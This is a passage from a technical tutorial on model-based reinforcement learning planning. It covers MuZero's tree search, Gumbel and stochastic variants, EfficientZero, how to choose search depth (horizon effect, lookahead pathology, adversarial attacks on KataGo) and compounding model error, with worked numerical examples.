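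Value equivalence also depends on the discount factor. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task, but the model predicts no reward and a move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at the next step. At γ = 0.9, both outcomes are worth 0.9, so the error doesn't change the action's value. At γ = 0.99, the action is still worth 0.9, but the model's prediction implies 0.99. MuZero's reward term discourages this error because it trains the model to predict each reward at the step where it occurs. Still, a designer who raises γ after training can't assume that a model fitted to the old values will predict the new ones accurately.

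### One search, from selection to action

MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of imagined futures one state at a time. For each action a in each state s of the tree, the search stores a visit count N(s, a), an average return Q(s, a), the policy prior P(s, a), and the predicted reward and next state. Each simulation has three stages.

**Selection.** The simulation starts at the present state and follows the action with the highest pUCT score, an abbreviation of "predictor + upper confidence bounds for trees":

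$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

Q is higher for actions that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is larger for actions with a high prior probability and few visits. Schrittwieser and colleagues set c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, so the factor in brackets rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations. An unvisited action has Q = 0. The simulation continues down the tree in this way until it takes an action with no state recorded beneath it.

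**Expansion.** The dynamics function predicts the reward and hidden state that follow from this action, and the search adds the new state to the tree. The prediction function supplies the leaf value v and a policy prior over the actions available from that state.

**Backup.** The search carries the result back up the path, giving each action a return G, the plan score from the first section counted from that action onward. It averages G into the action's Q and adds one to the action's visit count. (The 2019 paper prints this update with an index shifted by one, which would leave out the action's own reward.) In Atari, where returns vary widely between games, the search also rescales Q to between 0 and 1 before computing the scores.

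Because Q is an average, a good outcome deep in the tree affects the decision only gradually. If 100 simulations through an action have returned 0.297 each and the next one finds a line worth 0.9, the average rises only to 0.303. Raising the average above 0.594, twice its original value, would take 98 visits to the better line.

After its last simulation, MuZero chooses an action according to the visit counts at the current state. An action with N visits gets a probability proportional to N^{1/T}, where the *temperature* T controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 during training. If visits are split 31 to 19, the more visited action has a 62% chance at T = 1, 73% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.25.

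### A search worked by hand

Suppose two actions are available in the current state. The policy prior gives action A a probability of 0.8 and action B 0.2, but the leaf value is 0.3 for the state after A and 0.6 for the state after B. With no rewards along the way and γ = 0.99, a simulation that ends one step after A returns 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297, and one that ends one step after B returns 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594.

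Later simulations go deeper. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the value estimates agree with each other, so that a state two steps down A has a value of 0.3/0.99, or about 0.303, and backing it up over two steps gives 0.297 again. The values already lie between 0 and 1, so the example leaves out the rescaling. With the factor in brackets at 1.25, the two scores are

$$A:\; 0.297 + \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_A} \qquad\qquad B:\; Q_B + \frac{0.25\sqrt{N}}{1+N_B}$$

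where N is the total number of visits so far and Q_B is 0 until the search first tries B. (A's average is also 0 until its first visit.)

| Simulation | Visits to A and B before it | Score of A | Score of B | Action followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, broken by the prior) |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.797 | 0.250 | A |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.768 | 0.354 | A |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.730 | 0.433 | A |
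| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.697 | 0.500 | A |
| 6 | 5, 0 | 0.670 | 0.559 | A |
| 7 | 6, 0 | 0.647 | 0.612 | A |
| 8 | 7, 0 | 0.628 | 0.661 | B |
| 9 | 7, 1 | 0.651 | 0.948 | B |

After six simulations the search has not tried B, so the agent takes A, which is worth 0.297. This short search is worse than no search, because sampling an action from the policy prior would have averaged 0.8 × 0.297 + 0.2 × 0.594, or about 0.356.

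The search first tries B at the eighth simulation, and B's score then jumps because it now includes B's true value. After 20 simulations, both actions have the same number of visits. After 50, the budget MuZero used in Atari, B has 31 visits and the other action has 19. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the priors at the current state, which would sometimes make the search try B sooner but can also draw visits away from a good action.

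### How far 800 simulations reach

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, which gives about 35² = 1,225 possible sequences of two moves (one by each player). A search that treats all moves alike can't cover even that depth with 800 simulations.

The policy prior lets the search look further ahead by narrowing the moves it considers. If the prior leaves about two moves per position worth considering, the number of positions only doubles with each move. Each simulation adds one position to the tree, so 800 simulations fill it to a depth of eight (2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 positions) and cover more than half of the ninth level. Where the prior leaves only one plausible move per position, as in a forced series of captures, every simulation goes one move deeper than the last.

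The same narrowing can make the search miss strong moves. A strong move with a prior near zero may go unexplored for hundreds of simulations, and a quiet sacrifice ten moves deep can depend on several such moves in a row. The tree's depth therefore depends on the policy prior as well as the simulation budget, and the prior reflects the results of earlier searches.

MuZero's search can also go deeper than the five steps its model is unrolled for in training. Beyond that depth, the dynamics function has to continue from hidden states further along than any it produced in training. This did little visible harm in Go, where MuZero performed about as well as a search using AlphaZero's perfect model, even with 10 seconds per search, a hundred times longer than in training.

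### Searching with very few simulations

The result in the hand-worked example also occurs with other numbers. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a case with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1 and prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling from the prior yields 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that examines the two most probable actions and picks the better one yields 0.

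Their remedy, Gumbel MuZero, changes which actions the search examines at the present state. It draws a random number g(a) for each action from a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution of extreme values, and adds it to the action's *logit*, which is the logarithm of its prior up to a constant. The action with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the prior, and the m actions with the highest totals are a sample of m different actions. The search evaluates these and takes the one with the highest

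$$g(a) + \text{logit}(a) + \sigma(\hat q(a))$$

where q̂(a) is the action's estimated return and σ is any increasing function.

If the estimates are correct, this can't do worse on average than the policy prior. The action the prior would sample is always among the m candidates. That action has the highest total without the σ term, so another candidate can replace it only by having a higher estimated return. This holds for every draw of the random numbers, so it also holds on average.

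In Danihelka and colleagues' settings for board games, σ multiplies the return by the sum of 50 and the highest visit count. In the example with A and B, two simulations would try each action once, giving B an advantage of about 15 from the σ term and a disadvantage of about 1.4 from the prior. The random numbers almost never reverse B's overall lead, so the search finds the better action with two simulations, whereas pUCT needed more than 20 before B led in visits.

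When the budget is larger, Gumbel MuZero divides it by *sequential halving*. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it runs about 50 simulations across all 16, drops the worse half, runs 50 more on the remaining eight, and continues until one is left. The last two candidates together receive nearly half of the simulations, so the search can look deeper below the most promising moves. With few simulations, visit counts are a poor measure of most actions, so the network trains on a different target that raises the probability of actions that did better than the state's estimated value, lowers that of actions that did worse, and treats unvisited actions as average.

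Danihelka and colleagues trained both programs on 9 × 9 Go. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. A search with two simulations, one for each of two candidate moves, looks only one move ahead. The foresight Gumbel MuZero gained in training must therefore have come almost entirely from its value function, although the researchers measured its playing strength with 800 simulations. On a 19 × 19 board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero.

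An Atari agent may not need tree search when it acts. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with an agent that acts directly from its policy network and learns a model only to improve its training. In later work on board games, larger searches still help. *MiniZero* (2023) proposes starting Gumbel training with two simulations per move and raising the number near the end. In one example, training runs for 300 rounds and averages 16 simulations per move, with 200 per move in the last ten rounds, when the network is good enough to benefit from them.

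### Chance events and continuous actions

MuZero's dynamics function predicts a single next state for each action. This is a poor fit for games with dice, because search inside such a model undervalues the ability to react to random outcomes. Suppose a coin lands after the agent acts, and the right reply, which depends on how the coin landed, earns 1. A player who sees the coin before replying can always earn 1. A search with one predicted state for both outcomes must use the same reply for both, which earns 0.5 on average.

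*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero to handle chance events. Its model first predicts an *afterstate*, the situation after the agent's action but before the chance event, and then a probability for each chance outcome. The search picks actions with pUCT and samples chance outcomes from the predicted probabilities. Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, and it played Go as well as MuZero.

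Chance outcomes limit how deep a search can go with a given number of simulations. Two dice can land in 21 distinct ways, so even with only two plausible moves per turn, a backgammon search faces 42 branches after one turn and 1,764 after two. 800 simulations can't cover all of these, and the leaf value has to summarise much more of the game. A small search can still be enough for learning. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) combined Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel search and found that it learned well with two simulations.

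A robot's joint can apply any force within a range, so the search cannot try every action. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small set of candidate actions from the policy and searches only among those.

### Learning from less experience

MuZero's record Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero Reanalyze, which searches positions from stored games again with the latest network and uses the new results as training targets. With 200 million frames per game, it reached a median of 731% of the human score, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with that much data. It also used five real rewards in each value target instead of ten, because the rewards in an old game depend on choices that the current agent might no longer make.

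EfficientZero, first published in 2021, took this much further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies its main changes as stronger self-supervised learning and the *value prefix*. The self-supervised learning trains the predicted hidden state to match the one that the network computes from the real next observation. This gives up some of the freedom that value equivalence allows, but it lets the model learn from every frame, even when there is no reward. The value prefix is the total predicted reward over the next few steps. A model can often predict that a ball will be missed but not the exact frame on which the point will be lost, and predicting the total avoids penalising it for getting the frame wrong.

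The usual test for such agents is Atari 100k, which allows 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play, a fifty-thousandth of the data in MuZero's largest runs. In mid-2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor that searches before every action, as the best agent on this test. But *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared agents by hours of training, and EfficientZero V2 did poorly against agents that use more frames but process them faster. A designer with a fast simulator may prefer those agents, whereas on a physical robot each frame is hard to collect.

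Recent work in this line concerns bodies with many joints. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trained a version called EfficientZero-Multitask on several simulated humanoid tasks at once. Its average performance on the same eight tasks rose as it trained on more tasks together, with the total number of steps held fixed.

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on that agent and changes how it proposes actions. Earlier agents usually drew candidates from a bell curve for each joint, then trained the curve to make the best candidate more likely. When that candidate lies far from the centre, training can do this by widening the curve, which tends to leave the agent's movements noisy. The new method divides each joint's range into 31 bins. A body with 20 joints would then have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the agent samples bins for each joint separately, combines them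 into eight candidates, and searches those with 16 simulations. It then shifts its probabilities towards the best candidate, keeps that candidate, samples seven new ones and searches again.

After a million training steps, this agent averaged 613 on a task in which a simulated dog must run, compared with 406 for EfficientZero-Multitask and 229 for TD-MPC2. These figures average the best score from each training run, so they overstate how well all three agents typically perform. Restoring the bell curves while keeping the same candidates, simulations and two rounds of search lowered the agent's score by about 139 to 150 points on each of three humanoid tasks. The agent still scored below its strongest competitor on crawling, sitting and balancing.

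Its searches are shallow. If each of the eight candidates gets at least one simulation, the remaining eight simulations can extend a single line to a depth of at most nine, and they usually spread over several lines.

Researchers also use Gumbel search as a tool outside robotics. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses Gumbel AlphaZero, the version that is given the rules, to study what makes variants of a puzzle game harder.

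## Choosing the search depth

Once an agent has a discount factor and a model to search, its designer has to decide how many steps ahead each search should look. Each extra step can multiply the computation, and how much it helps depends on how accurate the value estimates are at the leaves.

### What depth buys when the model is exact

Suppose the model is exact, so the leaf value is the only source of error, and that it is wrong by at most ε in any state. Let h be the search depth. A plan's score weights the leaf value by γ^h, so an error of ε at the leaf shifts the score by at most γ^h ε. In the worst case, the search scores the best action too low by that amount and another action too high by the same amount, so a single decision costs at most 2γ^h ε. The agent searches again at every step and can repeat the mistake each time. Adding up the losses, with later ones discounted, gives

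$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_h}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma^h \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where V* is the best achievable value and V^{π_h} is the value the agent achieves with h-step search. The case h = 1 is a standard lemma, which *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on planning for continuous control, includes among the tools for its own analysis.

| Search depth h | Largest loss at γ = 0.9 | Largest loss at γ = 0.99 |
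|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18ε | 198ε |
| 5 | 11.8ε | 190ε |
| 10 | 7.0ε | 181ε |
| 50 | 0.1ε | 121ε |
| 100 | 0.0005ε | 73ε |

The bound halves with about every 7 steps of added search depth at γ = 0.9, and every 69 steps at γ = 0.99. With four actions, an exhaustive 7-step search covers 16,384 sequences, while a 69-step search would cover more than 10⁴¹. Halving the value function's error ε also halves the bound, so the agent with γ = 0.99 depends more on its value function.

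A higher discount factor requires a more accurate value function. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's discounted return can fall short of the optimum by more than 10 at γ = 0.9 or 100 at γ = 0.99. The bound on the loss from one-step search is below these limits only if the value function is accurate to within about 5.6% of its range at γ = 0.9 and about 0.5% at γ = 0.99.

A 2% error in the value function can keep an agent from ever collecting a reward. In a simple example, an agent can at each step either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing. At γ = 0.99, it should finish immediately. But if its value function values the state after waiting at 1.02 instead of 1, a one-step search scores waiting at 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. This is more than the reward for finishing, so the agent waits. It faces the same comparison at every later step and never collects the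 reward. A 50-step search makes this mistake only if the leaf value exceeds 1.65.

The smallest error that causes endless waiting under one-step search is about 0.0101, for which the bound allows a loss of 2, twice the actual loss. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) studies tasks that accumulate costs until the agent reaches a goal, and constructs a case showing that the factor of two in the corresponding bound can't be reduced. Its main result is less pessimistic because it weights each mistake by how often the agent visits the state where it happens. The paper also proves that if the only cost is the number of steps taken, the agent eventually reaches the goal as long as the value function's errors are all smaller than half a step. Two such errors add up to less than one step, so they can't make endless wandering appear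 to cost nothing.

An agent that carried out all h steps before searching again would risk the mistake only once every h steps. In a deterministic task, this changes the denominator of the bound to 1 − γ^h. At γ = 0.99 and h = 50, the largest loss falls from 121ε to 3.1ε. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound with this denominator, plus terms for model errors. These errors and chance events are the usual reasons to search again sooner.

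An agent can look further ahead with less computation by searching a few steps exhaustively and then following a fixed policy from each leaf. With four actions, five exhaustive steps produce 1,024 leaves, and extending each by 15 steps adds 15,360 model calls. An exhaustive 20-step search would need about a trillion calls. *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (2020) applies this method to repair problems and proves a bound for it that improves as the exhaustive part gets deeper. However, the extension follows only the fixed policy, so it can miss a reward that requires better choices.

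The analysis above doesn't determine how deep to search in chess or Go, where γ = 1 and the bound is infinite. In these games, the benefit of extra depth depends on where the leaf value is wrong and how the search combines those errors.

### Threats just beyond the last move searched

In 1973 Hans Berliner described a failure of chess programs that search to a fixed depth, which he called the *horizon effect*. Suppose a program searches six plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player, and the search shows that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Sacrificing a rook would delay that loss to the eighth ply, beyond the end of the search. If the program scores positions by counting material, with a queen worth 9 pawns and a rook 5, it appears to lose only 5 with the sacrifice and 9 without it. It therefore gives up the rook, then loses the queen anyway on the eighth ply, for a total loss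 of 14.

An eight-ply search would avoid this blunder, but a second delaying sacrifice could push the loss to the tenth ply. Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a gain too early because the better version it could have had by waiting lies beyond the search depth.

Material count is a reasonable leaf value in calm positions but a very poor one in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just captured a defended knight, the count shows a gain of 3, although the recapture will turn it into a loss of 6. *Quiescence search* addresses this by checking whether the position is quiet when the main search reaches its depth limit. If it isn't, the program continues with forcing moves only, usually captures and sometimes checks, until the position settles, and then evaluates it. In the rook example, it would play out the capture of the queen before scoring the sacrifice.

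Quiescence search ignores threats that unfold through quiet moves. It also works less well in games where positions seldom settle. In Go, a doomed group of stones can take many moves to capture, and a shallow search can score each delaying move as if it saved the group.

### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Searching deeper can lead to worse decisions, even though the horizon effect suggests that it would at least do no harm. Researchers first found this problem, known as *lookahead pathology*, in artificial games in the early 1980s, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022).

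It can arise from simple arithmetic. Take a game with two moves in every position, where a winning position has exactly one winning move. Suppose the program's evaluation misjudges each position 10% of the time, independently of the others. A losing position is one where both moves lead to a win for the opponent, and the search recognises it only if it judges both correctly. Looking one ply further therefore raises its error on losing positions from 10% to 19%. Its error on winning positions falls, but only from 10% to 9%. Working up the tree in this way, a program in a winning position finds the winning move with these probabilities:

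| Plies searched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the winning move | 90% | 86% | 83% | 77% | 73% |

Real chess programs improve with depth, possibly because neighbouring chess positions tend to have related values, whereas the evaluation errors in the example are independent. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, earlier studies showed that correlation among sibling positions is enough to remove the pathology from ordinary game-tree search. A 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues found that the pathology was worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation that takes few distinct values. It was rare in real games, but it could occur in certain chess endings and similar sub-games, and in some variants of the board game Kalah.

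Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search can also suffer from lookahead pathology, in which more search leads to worse decisions. They studied UCT, a common form of the search without a policy prior, in artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that a move other than the designated correct one throws away a win. At a rate of 0, every move by the winning side keeps the win, and at 1 only the correct move does. They used the chess program Stockfish to evaluate sampled chess positions and found that about 40 to 50% had a critical rate above 0.9.

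UCT scores a move by averaging the results beneath it. At a critical rate of 1, these averages quickly become less useful for comparing moves as the search deepens. With two moves per position, every position one ply below the winning move is a win, compared with half of those below the losing move. This difference halves with each further ply. Five plies down, about 69% of positions below the winning move are wins, compared with about 66% below the losing move, so a search that spreads its visits evenly can hardly tell the moves apart.

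Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT becomes pathological in such games, even with a perfect evaluation, if its exploration constant is large enough. For a search of 800 positions in games whose results are only +1 or −1, their proof requires a constant above 6,000, which makes the search explore almost uniformly. They also report finding pathology in experiments on a range of these games, but the theorem has little bearing on a well-tuned search.

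### Traps and adversaries

A selective search can also miss a danger only two plies away. In a *shallow trap*, a move looks attractive but gives the opponent a short forced win. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which 29 leave the program with a value of 0.9 and one leaves it with 0. An exhaustive two-ply search finds the refutation and scores the move at 0. Monte Carlo tree search that has tried each reply once averages the results and scores the move at 0.87. If the program also has a safe move worth 0.6, the search must visit the refutation another 14 times before the trap's average falls below 0.6.

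A policy prior can speed this up by directing visits to the refutation, or delay it if the prior for that reply is near zero. Ramanujan and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Ramanujan, argued that UCT tends to misjudge chess positions with shallow traps. Coquelin and Munos proved that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs to find the best move grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

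Learned value functions also have blind spots, and an opponent can look for them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level, though they were poor Go players in general. Their most effective method was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capture the group. Human experts learned to use this method without a computer's help.

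More search did not reliably protect KataGo because the value function repeated the same misjudgement at the leaves. If a value function rates a doomed group as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, the search will not favour a line that saves the group until it reaches the capture itself. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

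### A perfect simulator with a flawed value function

Search can expose errors in a value function even without an opponent. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added exhaustive search to trained Rainbow agents for Atari games. They used the real game emulator as the model, so every predicted state and reward was exact. Search still lowered the score in many cases, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was especially severe at a depth of one step.

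For example, in one frame of Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle, the ball was falling and the agent needed to move left. Its value function rated that action highest in the current state. After one step of search, however, the state reached by moving left had the lowest value, so the agent moved right. The low value was accurate, because the agent was about to lose the ball. But the value function overestimated the states that the other actions led to, because the agent had rarely taken those actions in such situations during training.

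In Breakout, the one-step search agreed with the original agent on only 18% of decisions. In Frostbite, they agreed on about 2%.

Hallak and colleagues attribute the failure to the search choosing the highest of many noisy estimates. If every leaf is really worth 0 and each estimate has a random error of about 1, the highest of 4 estimates averages about 1.0, and the highest of 1,024 averages about 3.2. A deeper tree has more leaves, so the search tends to pick a larger overestimate. The bound at the start of the section avoids this problem because it applies only when no error exceeds ε, but a designer who measures only the average error can't tell whether that condition holds.

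Because the noise is greater after unfamiliar actions, those actions gain an unfair advantage. Hallak and colleagues subtract an estimate of this advantage from their scores. With A actions, a typical leaf error of σ_o after the agent's usual action and σ_e after any other, the penalty is approximately

$$\gamma^h\left[\sqrt{2\log A}\left(\sigma_e\sqrt{h}-\sigma_o\sqrt{h-1}\right)-\frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}\right]$$

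The penalty grows with depth at first because the number of leaves increases, but discounting eventually reduces it. With four actions, σ_o = 1 and σ_e = 2, the penalty peaks at a depth of about 4 steps when γ = 0.9 and about 50 steps when γ = 0.99. A patient agent is again more exposed to errors in its value function, here at any depth it could realistically search. With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth and, in several games, reached more than double the original agent's score without further training.

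### What tree depth did for MuZero

MuZero's search avoids much of this trouble because the policy prior keeps it close to familiar actions. MuZero also uses search for several purposes, and depth may matter for some but not others. In the study introduced in the first section, Hamrick and colleagues separate three of these purposes: producing the network's training targets, choosing actions while the agent collects training data, and choosing actions in the final test.

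With one-step lookahead, the median score was 46.7% on the first section's scale, where full MuZero scores 100%. Deep search raised the median to 68.5% when used only for learning targets, 66.7% when used only for data collection, and 90.3% when used for both.

The eight tasks differ widely, which these medians don't show. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between tree depth and score, which is 1 if deeper trees always did better and −1 if they always did worse. It comes from a separate experiment that kept the number of simulations fixed and either limited the tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps or left it unlimited.

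| Task | Search for learning targets only | Search for data collection only | Both | Correlation of score with tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 × 9 board | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% | 0.96 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% | 0.59 |
| Acrobot, a jointed pendulum | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% | 0.55 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% | 0.52 |
| Humanoid, learning to stand | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% | −0.01 |
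| Cheetah, learning to run | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% | −0.14 |
| Hero, an Atari game set in a mine | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% | −0.27 |
| Minipacman, a simplified Pacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% | −0.88 |

Deeper trees clearly helped in the first four tasks and hurt in Minipacman. The other three correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero. Even where depth helped, two steps were enough for reasonable performance in Sokoban and Go. The agents searched only during training and chose their actions at test time directly from their policy, so these results concern how much search depth a network needs during training, not how much it can use when it acts.

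Hamrick and colleagues also varied the tree depth to which the search weighed promising actions against untried ones. Below that depth, it sampled actions from the policy prior. Changing the depth made a difference only in Go. In the other tasks, it was enough to weigh actions this way at the current state and sample the rest of each imagined action sequence from the prior.

On every task except Go, the researchers gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per decision at test time, instead of the usual 10 to 50. At 625, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline. When the true simulator replaced the learned model, the median was about 2 points above the baseline. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled with the simulator, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent could not tell from its few frames of input.

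Breadth-first search performed very poorly, as the first section described, which is consistent with the Breakout example. In Sokoban, which has five actions, trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest predicted value did much worse than following the policy prior without search.

Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast between Go and video games in the original MuZero. In Go, a trained agent kept getting stronger as its thinking time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move. Across the Atari games, MuZero's average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and then declined a little. It already did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing directly from the policy.

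Extra search helps MuZero less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model is less accurate in Atari. This is plausible for some games, but Hamrick and colleagues found only small gains even with a perfect simulator, which suggests another explanation as well. If the policy already chooses the right action in most states, search can improve little.

### Searching deeper only where it helps

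A fixed search depth is a compromise between states that need only a shallow search and states that need a deep one. Quiescence search varies the depth by position. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to learning.

Their example is a long chain of states with a reward at the end, similar to the corridor in the first section. Each round of policy improvement moves the reward's influence back one state with one-step lookahead and h states with h-step lookahead. But only the h states just before the last updated one benefit, so the agent wastes its deep searches everywhere else. With 1,000 states, two actions and a depth of 10, searching to full depth from every state takes about 1,024,000 evaluations per round. The agent makes the same progress with about 4,000 if it uses each depth from 2 to 10 only in the one state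 that needs it, and searches one step everywhere else.

Rosenberg and colleagues propose two ways to choose which states to search more deeply. In the first, the designer chooses how much the largest value error should shrink in each round. The agent searches one step everywhere, then searches deeper in states where the error is still too large. In the second, the designer fixes the share of states searched at each depth, for example 2-step search in 10% of states, 4-step in 5% and 8-step in 2%, and the agent uses these deeper searches in the states with the largest remaining errors.

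Both methods need an estimate of the optimal value, which the agent is trying to learn. In a 30 × 30 maze, the researchers obtained this estimate by merging neighbouring cells and solving the smaller maze. Among fixed depths from 1 to 7, an intermediate depth needed the least computation. The adaptive methods matched the best fixed depth at every setting tested without anyone having to know it in advance, and the budgeted version sometimes beat it.

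The researchers also trained agents on four Atari games, again with the exact emulator as the model. The adaptive agent learned faster than fixed depths of 0 to 3 in two games and about as fast as the best of them in the other two. It needed a separate value estimate for each depth and failed to converge with a single shared one. Because the emulator had no model error to accumulate, these results do not show how an adaptive agent would perform with a learned model.

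### How much lookahead a task needs

A task can last hundreds of steps and still require very little search. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure this with a deliberately simple planner. In each state, it tries every sequence of k actions. From the end of each sequence it plays on at random m times, averages the total rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. If m_k is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the planner at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the *effective horizon* of a task with A actions is

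$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

The logarithm converts random play into an equivalent number of search steps. With four actions, trying each action once and following it with 256 random continuations gives H = 1 + 4 = 5, because log₄ 256 = 4.

The corridor from the first section shows why length alone does not make a task hard. If an agent that enters the corridor can only walk forward, a single random continuation always reaches the exit. At γ = 0.95 the planner estimates the value of entering at 3.6 and prefers it to the immediate reward of 1, so the effective horizon is 1 despite the 20-step delay. Suppose instead that each step inside offers four actions, three of which end the task with no reward. Random play almost never reaches the exit, so the planner has to search all 20 steps exhaustively before it prefers the corridor to the reward of 1, and the effective horizon is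 at least 20.

Laidlaw and colleagues tabulated every state of 155 deterministic tasks drawn from Atari games, Procgen video games and simple grid worlds. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random. This was true of 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns without a world model, solved within five million steps, but of only 24 of the 60 it did not solve.

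Estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed to solve a task. They were typically off by a factor of 31, compared with about 100,000 for an older measure that ignores all rewards beyond a fixed planning window. For 86% of the tasks, they also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all. Always guessing success would have been right for 61%.

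The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which implies that learning them takes about 180 million steps of experience. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. The worst case for a task of that length is about 10²⁵ steps, so the effective horizon explains most of the gap between theory and practice, but it does not precisely predict how much experience an agent needs.

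In practice, H is useful as a rough test. If a few steps of search followed by random play already find good actions, a deep search is probably unnecessary. But a designer can't simply set the search depth to H, because H is based on random play beyond the search, and an agent with a good learned value function may need far less depth. Calculating H also requires a complete table of the task's states, and Laidlaw and colleagues developed it only for deterministic tasks with a limited set of actions.

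### A procedure for picking a depth

These results suggest an order of work for the designer.

1. Measure the error of the leaf value by comparing its predictions with the returns the agent really obtains. The sample should include states that follow actions the agent rarely takes, because search will visit them too.

2. Compare the affordable depth with the half-life of γ. If the computer can search 5 steps and the half-life is 69, better value estimates are likely to help more than extra depth.

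3. Test depths of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, where 0 means acting directly from the policy. Each depth should get the same computing time per decision, and the planning method should otherwise stay the same. At a success rate of about 80%, it takes roughly 500 episodes per depth to detect a difference of 5 points.

4. If an exact simulator is available, repeat the test with it. A score that falls with depth even in the simulator points to the leaf value or the search method. If it falls only with the learned model, the model is the likelier cause.

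5. Check the worst decisions as well as the average. If failures cluster in a few kinds of state, such as exchanges in chess or narrow doorways for a robot, deeper search in those states is cheaper than deeper search everywhere. If the agent has opponents, some of the tests should involve opponents trained to beat it.

6. Choose the shallowest depth whose score is within the margin of error of the best, and repeat the test after any substantial retraining, because a better value function may make some of the search unnecessary.

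A designer following this procedure would choose the shortest of the three planning windows compared in *VIGOR*, because the longer ones slowed learning without clearly improving the final return.

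## Shortening the planning horizon when the model is inaccurate

When tests like those in the previous section suggest that the model is causing poor decisions, the designer can collect more data and train a better one. In the meantime, the agent may do better if it relies on the model for fewer steps. The designer can stop the search sooner, or lower the planning discount factor so that distant predictions carry less weight.

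### How small errors compound

A learned model usually predicts one step at a time. To look ten steps ahead, the planner feeds the model its own output nine times, so every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Researchers call the resulting growth in error *compounding error*.

How fast the error grows depends on the environment as well as the model. Suppose that at each step the environment multiplies the existing error by L and the model adds an error of 0.01. After k steps the total error is 0.01 × (1 + L + … + L^(k−1)).

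| Environment | L | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fade, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl | 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Errors persist, as in a running estimate of position | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
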